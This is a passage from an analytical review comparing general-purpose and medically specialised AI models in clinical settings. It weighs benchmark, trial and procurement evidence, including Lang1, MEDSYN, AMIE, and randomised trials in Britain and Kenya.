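The comparison puts the general-purpose models at a disadvantage in some ways. The newest ones tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are far behind those on sale in late 2026, and the researchers tuned neither. They also had to estimate GPT-4o's probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. Patients with the same count were tied, which probably lowered its score. The 70B model came within five points of Lang1 even though the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, using a low-compute method called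 LoRA. A current frontier model tuned on the same labels might well match Lang1, but it would then be a specialised model too.

Lang1 also kept its lead over Llama at another hospital. In predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, the version of Lang1 tuned at NYU scored 66.4%, and a similarly tuned Llama scored 60.8%. Both scores are low, but the change of hospital was probably not the main reason, because tuning Lang1 on the Boston hospital's own data raised its score only to 67.7%.

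General training is still useful for this kind of work. The best model in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) was the general-purpose Mistral-7B with further pretraining on hospital records. It led on all four prediction tasks, and scored lower on every one without that further pretraining. But when the researchers replaced the plain-language descriptions of events in the records with clinical codes, AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. The model evidently used what it had already learned about the words.

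### Why the two NYU results are compatible

Oermann led the *Nature Medicine* study and is a corresponding author of the Lang1 paper. Three of his Lang1 co-authors also worked with him and Vishwanath on the distraction experiment. Judging by the titles alone, the group has argued both that general-purpose models beat specialised ones and that general-purpose models are not clinical enough.

The two studies tested different tasks and different kinds of specialised system. One tested products that answer clinicians' questions. Answers about how to treat a condition are usually in the public literature, which a general-purpose model was probably trained on. The other study tested Lang1, a model that NYU Langone had trained on its own patients' outcomes. No public source records which of those patients were readmitted within 30 days. A hospital could sensibly use a general-purpose model for its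 clinicians' questions and a model like Lang1 to plan its beds.

The Lang1 results offer some support for this explanation. Without any tuning, DeepSeek R1 predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 94.2%, only 1.7 points below Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the warning signs of death are well described in published case reports. On insurance denials, which the literature hardly covers, the best untuned model scored almost 24 points below Lang1. Deaths may also be easier to predict than denials, since very sick patients are easy to recognise in any hospital's notes.

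Both results are convenient for NYU Langone, which runs its own version of GPT and trains its own models, because neither gives it much reason to buy a clinical tool. That is a reason to want other hospitals to repeat the work, though it is not evidence against either set of scores.

### Medical images and light tuning

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose and medical versions from the same model families, such as Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. The study tested 18 models on 12 public datasets, including X-rays, microscope slides, skin photographs and images of the retina.

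Without further training, the medical versions were about seven percentage points more accurate than the general-purpose versions on questions about images (95% interval 1 to 12). They were also about four points more accurate on diagnosis, but that difference could be due to chance. Their advantage was clearest on the kinds of image they had been trained on.

The researchers then lightly tuned the general-purpose models. For diagnosis, they left the image-processing part of each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. On one set of chest X-rays, this raised the general-purpose models' average AUROC from 50.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 84.5%. The models already contained the features needed to recognise disease but had not learned to connect them with diagnoses. Overall, the lightly tuned general-purpose models beat the untuned medical ones by 18 points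 on diagnosis and nine on questions.

This comparison is realistic for a hospital with some labelled images, but it is uneven because only one side had been trained on the target task. Zhong and colleagues trained both sides on the target task, using image types that were not in the medical models' original training. The general-purpose models led by five or six points, but only the lead on questions was statistically significant.

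The tuning is "light" in the computing power it needs, but it can still require a lot of data. The chest X-ray set has 223,414 training images, and few hospitals could label that many. On the smallest set, with 364 retina photographs, the tuned general-purpose models still averaged 77.9%, compared with 75.9% for the best untuned medical model. A general-purpose model tuned on labelled X-rays is also itself medically specialised. The study therefore shows that specialisation still helps, but that a little training on the right images can replace a great deal of broader medical training.

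The frontier models in this study were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced both. Even so, the small general-purpose models still scored below o3 on the hardest set of questions after tuning.

### MEDSYN and the cardiology result

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MEDSYN* that small medical models beat the leading general-purpose ones in cardiology and respiratory medicine. Their benchmark has 452 difficult cases from an American and a Chinese journal, averaging more than eight images each. In these specialties, three medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right final diagnosis 64.1% of the time. Five proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, averaged 60.0%. Open general-purpose models about ten times the size of the medical ones averaged 46.2%.

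This result may rest on as few as 13 cases. With 13 cases, the three medical models would have given 39 answers in total and the five proprietary models 65, and the percentages exactly match 25 out of 39 and 39 out of 65. A multiple of 13 would also fit, but if there were only 13 cases, the medical models led by about half a case per model.

The same medical models averaged about 35% across all the English-language cases, while the proprietary models averaged 62%. Chen and colleagues suspect that medical tuning taught the models how heart tracings relate to what the heart is doing. They did not test this, and with eight specialties, one would expect an occasional good result by chance.

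MEDSYN provides better evidence of what general-purpose models lack. When the researchers replaced the images with experts' written findings, accuracy on the English cases rose from 60.5% to 75.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 64.1% to 75.4% for o3. Two senior physicians averaged 72.1% with the images. Much of the models' difficulty was therefore in reading the images. Medical tuning had not solved this problem. Two of the medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu, beat their general-purpose base by three to five points with the images, but they too improved by 14 to 17 points with written findings.

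### Radiology in 2026

Training on a hospital's own image archive looks more promising. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, November 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a vision-language model trained on almost a million neuroimaging examinations from routine care. On test data from several countries, it outperformed frontier general-purpose models and other medical models at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities, and at writing full reports. It was also harder to mislead with a false clinical assumption than leading models from OpenAI and Google. The private archive is probably why Neuro-VL did better, but its developers ran the comparison themselves.

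Models tuned for medicine in general have done less well. *RadMatch* (2026) checks reports on X-rays and CT scans finding by finding. Among ten models that write chest X-ray reports, those built specifically for chest X-rays did best. MedGemma 27B, a general medical model, came last on two of the three datasets because it wrote chat-style answers and hedged about findings that the images did not support. None of the ten was a proprietary frontier model.

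A newer and much smaller model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, has done well for its size. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), it answered 66.3% of questions about chest X-rays correctly. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model more than six times as large, got 69.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The majority answer of three human readers was right 76.3% of the time. However, models can get some of these questions right without using the X-ray, so both models' scores may overstate how well they read X-rays.

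The same small model shows why a good AUROC is not enough. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), it was the best of five models at ranking MRI scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled them, with an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.709 for the next best. But it labelled 92.7% of the scans "severe". AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a hospital would have to reset the cut-off between categories before using the model's answers. On written radiology reports, the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B did better than MedGemma.

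General-purpose models are improving quickly on difficult radiology cases. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025), Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, trainees 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. Two months earlier, every major model Singh's laboratory tested had scored below the trainees. The laboratory's revised test has 200 cases and also scores whether a model's confidence is justified. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on it, and the best of the 16 models tested, a group that included Claude Fable, scored 758 (The Decoder, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*).

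*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, attributes such failures to a lack of dense domain knowledge. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they only show that general-purpose models trail radiologists, and a specialised model might trail radiologists too.

### A cardiology trial without medical fine-tuning

Inherited heart muscle diseases are a good example of a narrow subspecialty, since more than half of US states have no specialist centre for the best-known one. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's AMIE system could help general cardiologists with such patients, using the records of 107 consecutive patients at a Stanford clinic. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without, and subspecialists compared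 the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

The subspecialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

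The benefit varied widely between cardiologists. One reported saving more than half the usual time in 93% of cases, while another reported delays in 70%. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologist noticed an invented claim that could have mattered clinically.

AMIE had no medical training beyond what its base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, already contained, so this trial is not evidence that further medical training helps. According to the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the researchers changed only the prompts and the procedure, using nine patients' cases. They put four of these in the prompt as examples, with sample assessments written by a subspecialist. AMIE used the examples to draft an assessment, searched the web, used the results to criticise its draft, and revised it. The researchers used the other five cases to choose this procedure over simpler ones, based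 on one subspecialist's preferences.

AMIE's specialisation, then, consisted of four worked examples and a sequence of steps. The trial compared cardiologists with and without AMIE but had no third group using an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the specialised procedure added. Plain Gemini 2.0 Flash might have helped almost as much, and a late-2026 model might do better with no special procedure.

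AMIE also worked only from text reports of the heart scans and tracings, whereas the cardiologists could look at the originals. Human experts had therefore already read the images, a task that held models back in MEDSYN. One of AMIE's mistakes came from not having the dates of two heart function tests. It treated the results as contradictory and assumed one must be wrong, but both were right because the patient had received treatment between the tests.

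Giving a model documents can also partly specialise it. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, gave an OpenAI model a Japanese guideline on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. They did not write any code or train the model. On 71 questions from non-specialist doctors, blinded evaluators rated its answers above those of five board-certified cardiologists. Again, the study compared the model with doctors, not with the same model without the guideline.

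### Small models on a hospital's own computers

In August 2023, Alberta's public health service told its staff not to enter confidential information into unapproved AI programs such as ChatGPT. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for models that Canadian emergency departments could run themselves instead. They compared nine general-purpose and eight medically tuned models, each with about 9 billion parameters or fewer, on a single graphics processor.

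The general-purpose models in the study did better, but the groups were badly matched because several of the medical models were built to summarise or simplify text and could not answer exam questions. A fairer comparison is between Llama 3 8B, which scored 59.7% on MedQA, and a medical variant, which scored 57.2%. The models are also old, and the best in the study, Microsoft's Phi-3 small, scored 63.9%, far below the leading general-purpose models on the same exam.

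Newer small models are still much less accurate than large ones on difficult cases. On the English cases in MEDSYN, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL scored 40.2% in its 8B version and 49.9% in its 32B version, compared with 64.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Letting a small model look things up can close part of the gap, as it did for Qwen3-14B on LiveMedBench. But on a narrow prediction task with plenty of labelled data, a hospital may lose no accuracy by using a small model, as with Lang1.

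The hospital's main gain is privacy, since patient notes never leave its own systems. Removing names before sending notes to an outside company gives weaker protection. Jiang and colleagues warn that a language model may be able to identify the patient from what remains. The hospital can also inspect the model's weights, adapt them to its own patients and keep a tested version for as long as it likes, whereas an outside supplier may change or withdraw a model.

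The cost of training a specialised model is moderate for a large institution. Training the 1B version of Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors, or roughly $180,000 at cloud prices. That covers the computing for one training run, but not staff, record preparation or upkeep. Starting from an existing open model is cheaper, though Jiang and colleagues found that such models stopped improving earlier.

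A hospital with strict privacy rules can sometimes still use a large model. NYU Langone gives its clinicians a privacy-compliant version of GPT, and Jiang and colleagues also ran the 671B DeepSeek R1 on patient notes. For hospitals that can afford the hardware or negotiate privacy-compliant access, the reasons to choose a small model are its cost and how well it does a particular task.

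## Whether test scores show clinical competence

The case against specialised products assumes that test scores measure medical competence. Competence means doing the real job well, and doing so reliably. For a system that gives medical advice, it has four levels:

1. Knowledge: the system gives the right answer to a clearly stated question.
2. Robustness: it still gives that answer when the wording changes, or when irrelevant or conflicting details appear.
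3. Use: a person who consults it makes a better decision than they would have made without it.
4. Health: patients do better as a result.

An exam would not detect several failures that can happen when a patient asks a model for help. Suppose a student suddenly gets a terrible headache, which may mean bleeding around the brain. A model that can name this danger in an exam may still miss it when the student describes the pain vaguely. If the model does give the right warning, the student may go to bed anyway. If he goes to hospital, the doctors there may be unable to help him.

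MedQA mostly tests knowledge. HealthBench and the physicians' ratings at NYU also give credit for clear and cautious answers, but the raters do not have to act on those answers.

### Changing the question

Robustness is the easiest of the other three levels to test, because researchers can alter a question and ask it again. When Vishwanath and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question, accuracy fell by up to 17.9%.

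Doctors often have to revise their judgement of a case when they learn something new. SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions from ten international collections, tests how well a model does this. Each question presents a short case, adds a new fact, and asks how much more or less likely a diagnosis or treatment has become. For example, a question might describe a suspected heart attack, then add that pressing on the patient's chest reproduces the pain. The scoring compares the model's answer with the spread of answers from an expert panel, since good doctors may disagree. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, warns that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions may still do poorly on this test. It also reports that models' safety scores in the first version of the Stanford and Harvard harm benchmark correlated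 only moderately with their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.

Other researchers use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. MCML (2026), a research centre in Munich, describes a "dynamic" version that Pan, Jian and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in July. It can reveal weaknesses that fixed benchmarks may miss. Red-teaming is useful to developers who want to repair faults, but it is a poor guide to how often clinicians would encounter them, because it concentrates on the conditions in which a system fails.

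A system must be accurate as well as robust, as SAIL Lab's results for Claude Opus 5 show. The lab asked the model paired versions of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and counted how often its answer changed between versions. On 500 questions from the PadChest collection, the answer changed in 5.8% of pairs, and accuracy was 72%. On 500 from the VinDr collection, it changed in 10.6% of pairs, but accuracy was only 15%. The correct answer to every VinDr question was yes, but the model answered yes to only about 15% of the questions in each collection, so it may have tended to answer no whatever the image showed. A model that always answered no would never change its answer, but it would get every VinDr question wrong.

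Some newer benchmarks resemble clinical work more closely. PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues built in 2026 from 100 real requests for specialist advice, tests a model in a simulated record system. Tasks take an average of 27 steps in the system's software. The benchmark checks whether the model found the right information, reasoned correctly, took the right action and documented it. A high score would be better evidence of competence than a high score on MedQA, although the benchmark still doesn't test the person using the model.

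### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* provides the clearest evidence that a knowledgeable model may not help its users. In late 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, including one about a sudden headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

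When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group did better. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Participants averaged about 43%, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't.

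The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, which suggests that users had left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, so users chose barely better than chance.

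The models caused some of the failures. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of two common kinds of test predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about HealthBench, because language models wrote most of its conversations.

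All three models are now old, and the setting was artificial. Participants were acting out an illness, so they could not notice a symptom that the scenario left out, and they had no reason to be frightened. Real patients might describe their symptoms better or worse. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone needs urgent care. Those improvements address two of the problems in the trial and could matter a great deal, because more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company credits physician-led evaluation for the improvements, but having physicians judge replies does not show what users do after reading them.

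Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead to better results with real users. In a University of Oxford release (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior researchers, compares the testing he wants to clinical trials of new medicines. Repeating this trial with current models would not be expensive, because participants received only £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total.

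### Physicians working with a model

The early trials found that models helped doctors only a little, although doctors should get more out of a model than laypeople do because they know which details matter and can recognise a bad suggestion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a second trial by Goh's group, had 92 physicians decide how to manage patients.

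In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) later gave the same cases to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The table gives the median scores.

| | Diagnosis, six cases | Management, five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

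In diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unassisted physicians, but access to it raised physicians' scores by only two points, so they gained little of its advantage. In management, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the model's own ability may have been the main limit. The newer model scored far higher on the management cases, but no physician used it in these experiments, so its score does not show how much it would improve physicians' decisions.

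Small numbers of cases also make the scores uncertain, so the newer model's lead over unassisted physicians in diagnosis could be due to chance. Its lead in management is too large to be explained by chance, but *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, disputes that this lead shows the model is superior. As the title suggests, a scoring guide may reward listing many options. A model can write a long list in seconds, while a busy doctor may write down only what they intend to do.

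Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1 on the unedited records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of care. Two other physicians graded the lists, and nearly always said they couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written them. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, its lead had narrowed, and it did so for 62 patients, compared with 60 and 53.

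This is good evidence that the model can apply its diagnostic knowledge to real records. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results. In a separate set of 143 published cases, accuracy was 73.5% on those that appeared after the model's training data ended and 79.8% on earlier ones, which was not a significant difference. Judging by the percentages, however, only about 34 of the cases were newer, so the comparison could have missed a moderate decline.

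But listing diagnoses is only part of emergency medicine. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The comparison also used only text, so neither the doctors nor the model could look at the patient, which probably put the doctors at a greater disadvantage.

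Two trials described earlier suggest that clinicians can gain more from AI than Goh and colleagues first found. General cardiologists made fewer serious errors with Google's AMIE, and physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues wrote better management plans when they could use AI. Both trials tested clinicians using AI, but neither measured whether patients became healthier.

### Patients in Kenya

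A trial at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, measured patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials worldwide to test whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients. The patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. As the officers type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the information to GPT-4o and automatically displays advice.

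In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

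After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (below 1 means fewer failures). The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

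Even the adjusted result could easily be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They call any benefit modest, which is fair in absolute terms. But only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a failure to begin with, so preventing five would cut failures by a quarter, and the trial was too small to show whether that happened.

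The tool improved the clinicians' recorded work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes as satisfactory when the clinician had used AI. Antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost four cents, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software. Clinicians did not clearly improve at prescribing antibiotics correctly or at diagnosing and treating high blood pressure.

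Like the British volunteers, clinicians often didn't act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

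An earlier study at the same clinics, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with a nearly identical tool. The network had encouraged them to use it, whereas the randomised trial added no incentives, so the earlier result may show what is possible when clinicians are more attentive. The earlier result is also compatible with the lack of a clear effect on health, because most primary care patients recover within two weeks even if the treatment plan is imperfect. A clinic can therefore prevent many errors without preventing many treatment failures.

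Some benefits would also take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the defect on any other day. Missing such a defect might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days, but it could affect the child for life. One case cannot show how often this happens, or how often the tool leads to an unnecessary referral.

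The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

### Doctors have to pass exams too

If medical school graduates can qualify largely by passing exams, dismissing a model's exam results may seem unfair. Patients' alternative to a model is the care available now, with its delays and missed diagnoses, and sometimes they have no doctor at all. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries.

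This is a good answer to anyone who would reject AI because it makes mistakes. If a system makes fewer serious mistakes than the care it replaces, patients are better off with it, even if some of its mistakes look odd. The argument also supports giving test scores some weight, because a system that does badly on medical exams is unlikely to be safe, and the emergency cases in Boston suggest that success on published cases can carry over to real records.

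A medical exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know and do. Examiners can trust the sample because people who know the tested material usually have related abilities, and because candidates also have to treat patients under supervision. A language model may know the tested material without having those related abilities. The models in the British trial mostly scored above the usual 60% pass mark on MedQA, yet one gave opposite advice to two people who had described the same emergency in similar words, which one would not expect from a doctor who had passed.

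A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug endangers their own patients, but the same mistake in a popular model could affect everyone who asks about the drug. A comparison of average error rates would not show that risk. On the other hand, a developer can correct the model once, while a medical school would have to retrain many doctors.

The appeal to existing care is a reason to run trials that compare AI with it, as the British and Kenyan trials did. In the British trial, people who used the 2024 models were worse than the control group at identifying conditions and no better at deciding what to do. The Kenyan clinicians kept better records with AI, but their patients' health did not clearly improve. Newer models may do better in both settings, and existing care is easier to improve on where people have little access to it. High test scores are a good reason to run such trials, but they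 do not predict the results well enough to replace the trials.

### General-purpose and specialised systems

Little of this evidence favours either kind of system. Both medically tuned and untuned models have outscored physicians in simulated consultations. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a tuned version of Google's PaLM 2 had the right diagnosis among its top three in 90% of text consultations with actors playing patients, compared with 76% for primary care doctors. In a later study with images and documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the supplement lists without any fine-tuning, did so in 80%, compared with the doctors' 68%. The cases and the doctors differed, so comparing the two results does not show what tuning added. In both studies the doctors also worked by live text chat, so they could not examine anyone.

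The Kenyan tool combines the two approaches. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, but Penda Health's software gives it a clinical role, steers it towards Kenyan guidelines and puts its advice into the patient record. The trial had no comparison group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much these additions helped. They do seem aimed at the right problem, because clinicians get advice without having to remember to ask for it.

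The British trial is more directly relevant to general-purpose models, because most of the public use these, while OpenEvidence is meant for clinicians. But the trial is not evidence that medical tuning would have helped. Users would also have given a tuned model incomplete descriptions, unless it had been trained to ask for the missing details, and developers of general-purpose models can train for that too.

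Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman told Spichak that he sees OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference material, and that nobody expects reference material to necessarily affect outcomes. That view is reasonable for a tool that looks up a drug dose, where the main concern is whether the dose is right, but less so for one that proposes a diagnosis or a complete treatment plan. The evidence a product needs should therefore depend on what clinicians use it for, whether the model is general-purpose or medically specialised.

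A direct trial could randomly assign clinicians to a clinical tool or a general-purpose model and follow their patients. It would probably have to be larger than the Kenyan trial, because two good systems are likely to differ less from each other than either differs from having no AI. A trial that counted serious errors in clinicians' decisions would need far fewer patients than one that counted deaths or hospital admissions, so it would be more practical. It would also need to record whether clinicians followed the advice, since a better model may make little difference if they ignore it.

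## Choosing between general and specialised products

Hospitals are choosing products now, before anyone has run the trials that would show which kind does more for patients. They are buying a configured product with a contract, rather than a model alone. The configuration includes the model's version, the sources it can search, its standing instructions and its access to patient records, so two hospitals that both buy GPT can give their doctors quite different tools. The contract settles who may use the data, who pays if the product causes harm, and whether the supplier can change the product without asking.

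Oermann and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both tested general-purpose models with web search switched on. A hospital that uses ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's standard product for large organisations, often can't do the same. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) prohibits web search with identifiable patient information, because a search can pass that information to another company, and recommends turning the feature off. Doctors at a hospital that follows this advice use the model without a feature it had in the tests.

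### A general-purpose model with a health-data agreement

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and their business partners to keep patient data confidential, as The Decoder explains. A hospital that wants to put such data into a chatbot therefore needs a business associate agreement, a contract in which the supplier agrees to protect the data. OpenAI's agreement does not cover ChatGPT Business or the consumer versions of ChatGPT, so it does not protect patient notes that a doctor pastes into a personal account.

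One current product is ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) named eight early customers, including Cedars-Sinai, HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital. The product answers clinical questions with citations, drafts letters and discharge summaries, and can draw on a hospital's own policies. OpenAI promises not to train its models on what customers enter. In September, it added links to Epic's patient records and to nine official databases, such as DailyMed for drug labels (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026).

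Both this description and the evidence of quality come from the supplier. In OpenAI's tests with patient records, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings. About 39 ratings were therefore not "safe", and OpenAI does not explain how serious the problems were. The tests included no rival product, so they don't help a hospital choose between suppliers. The January announcement also cited the early Penda Health study, in which Kenyan clinicians made fewer errors with AI, but the later randomised trial there found no clear improvement in patients' health.

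ChatGPT for Healthcare is a clinical tool built on a general-purpose model, because OpenAI sells it for medical work. OpenAI describes the models inside it as "built for healthcare" and reports that feedback from more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 600,000 answers, informed their training. A hospital that chooses this product because it thinks medical training is unnecessary is probably still buying a model that has had some.

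Hospitals have no list price to compare. OpenAI directs large hospitals to its sales team, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that the company publishes neither a price nor a minimum number of users for ChatGPT Enterprise. Besides paying the fee, hospitals that use ChatGPT Enterprise or the API must control who has access, monitor how staff use the system, keep backups and delete data they no longer have permission to hold. If a hospital breaches HIPAA because it left one of the listed risky features switched on in ChatGPT Enterprise, the hospital alone is liable. ChatGPT for Healthcare has a separate guide, which buyers would need to check to see whether that product places lighter duties on them.

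### A clinical tool

OpenEvidence has signed up large health systems quickly. Sutter Health (2026) announced in February that its doctors would be able to use the product inside Epic. Mount Sinai (2026) followed in March and gave access to nurses and pharmacists too. Cedars-Sinai joined in May and NewYork-Presbyterian in July, according to HLTH's *OpenEvidence Expands Clinical AI Platform Across New York City Medical Centers* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* reports that the tool links medical literature to a patient's medications, allergies and earlier procedures, and that the hospital plans to add its own treatment protocols.

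Sutter, Mount Sinai and Cedars-Sinai all chose the advertising-funded version of OpenEvidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, said at the time that it was developing an advertising-free version for large health systems. Shaun Miller, chief health informatics officer at Cedars-Sinai, compared the advertising with that in medical journals. The comparison is imperfect, because a question typed into a clinical tool reveals what the doctor is deciding at that moment. A hospital should ask whether the question or the patient's record influences which advertisement appears, and have the answer written into the contract.

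None of the three health systems ran a pilot first. Nicholas Gavin of Mount Sinai told Fierce Healthcare that his organisation runs pilots when necessary and that one was not necessary here. Miller wanted equal access and broad early feedback, and plans to evaluate the tool while it is in use. But once everyone has a tool, there is no comparison group. A hospital could avoid this with little extra effort by introducing the product in a few departments at a time, in random order, and comparing the departments that have it with those still waiting.

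### A system of the hospital's own

A hospital can also build a system around another developer's general-purpose model. *Health system-wide access to generative artificial intelligence*, by Malhotra, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, describes how NYU Langone gave its staff wide access to a private service running OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. NYU Langone's library guide lists a private, HIPAA-compliant tool called UltraVioletAI, and includes a warning to staff that Microsoft's Copilot is secure but not HIPAA-compliant.

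Duke's health system built Scout, which searches and summarises patients' records and cites the notes it used. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks in 11 months. The busiest fifth did 59% of the tasks, or about 90 each. Everyone else averaged about 16, though many of them had access for only part of that time. When use is this uneven, a hospital that paid a fixed fee for every employee would pay mostly for people who rarely open the product. Suppliers usually charge for API use by the amount of text, which avoids that problem but makes the bill harder to predict.

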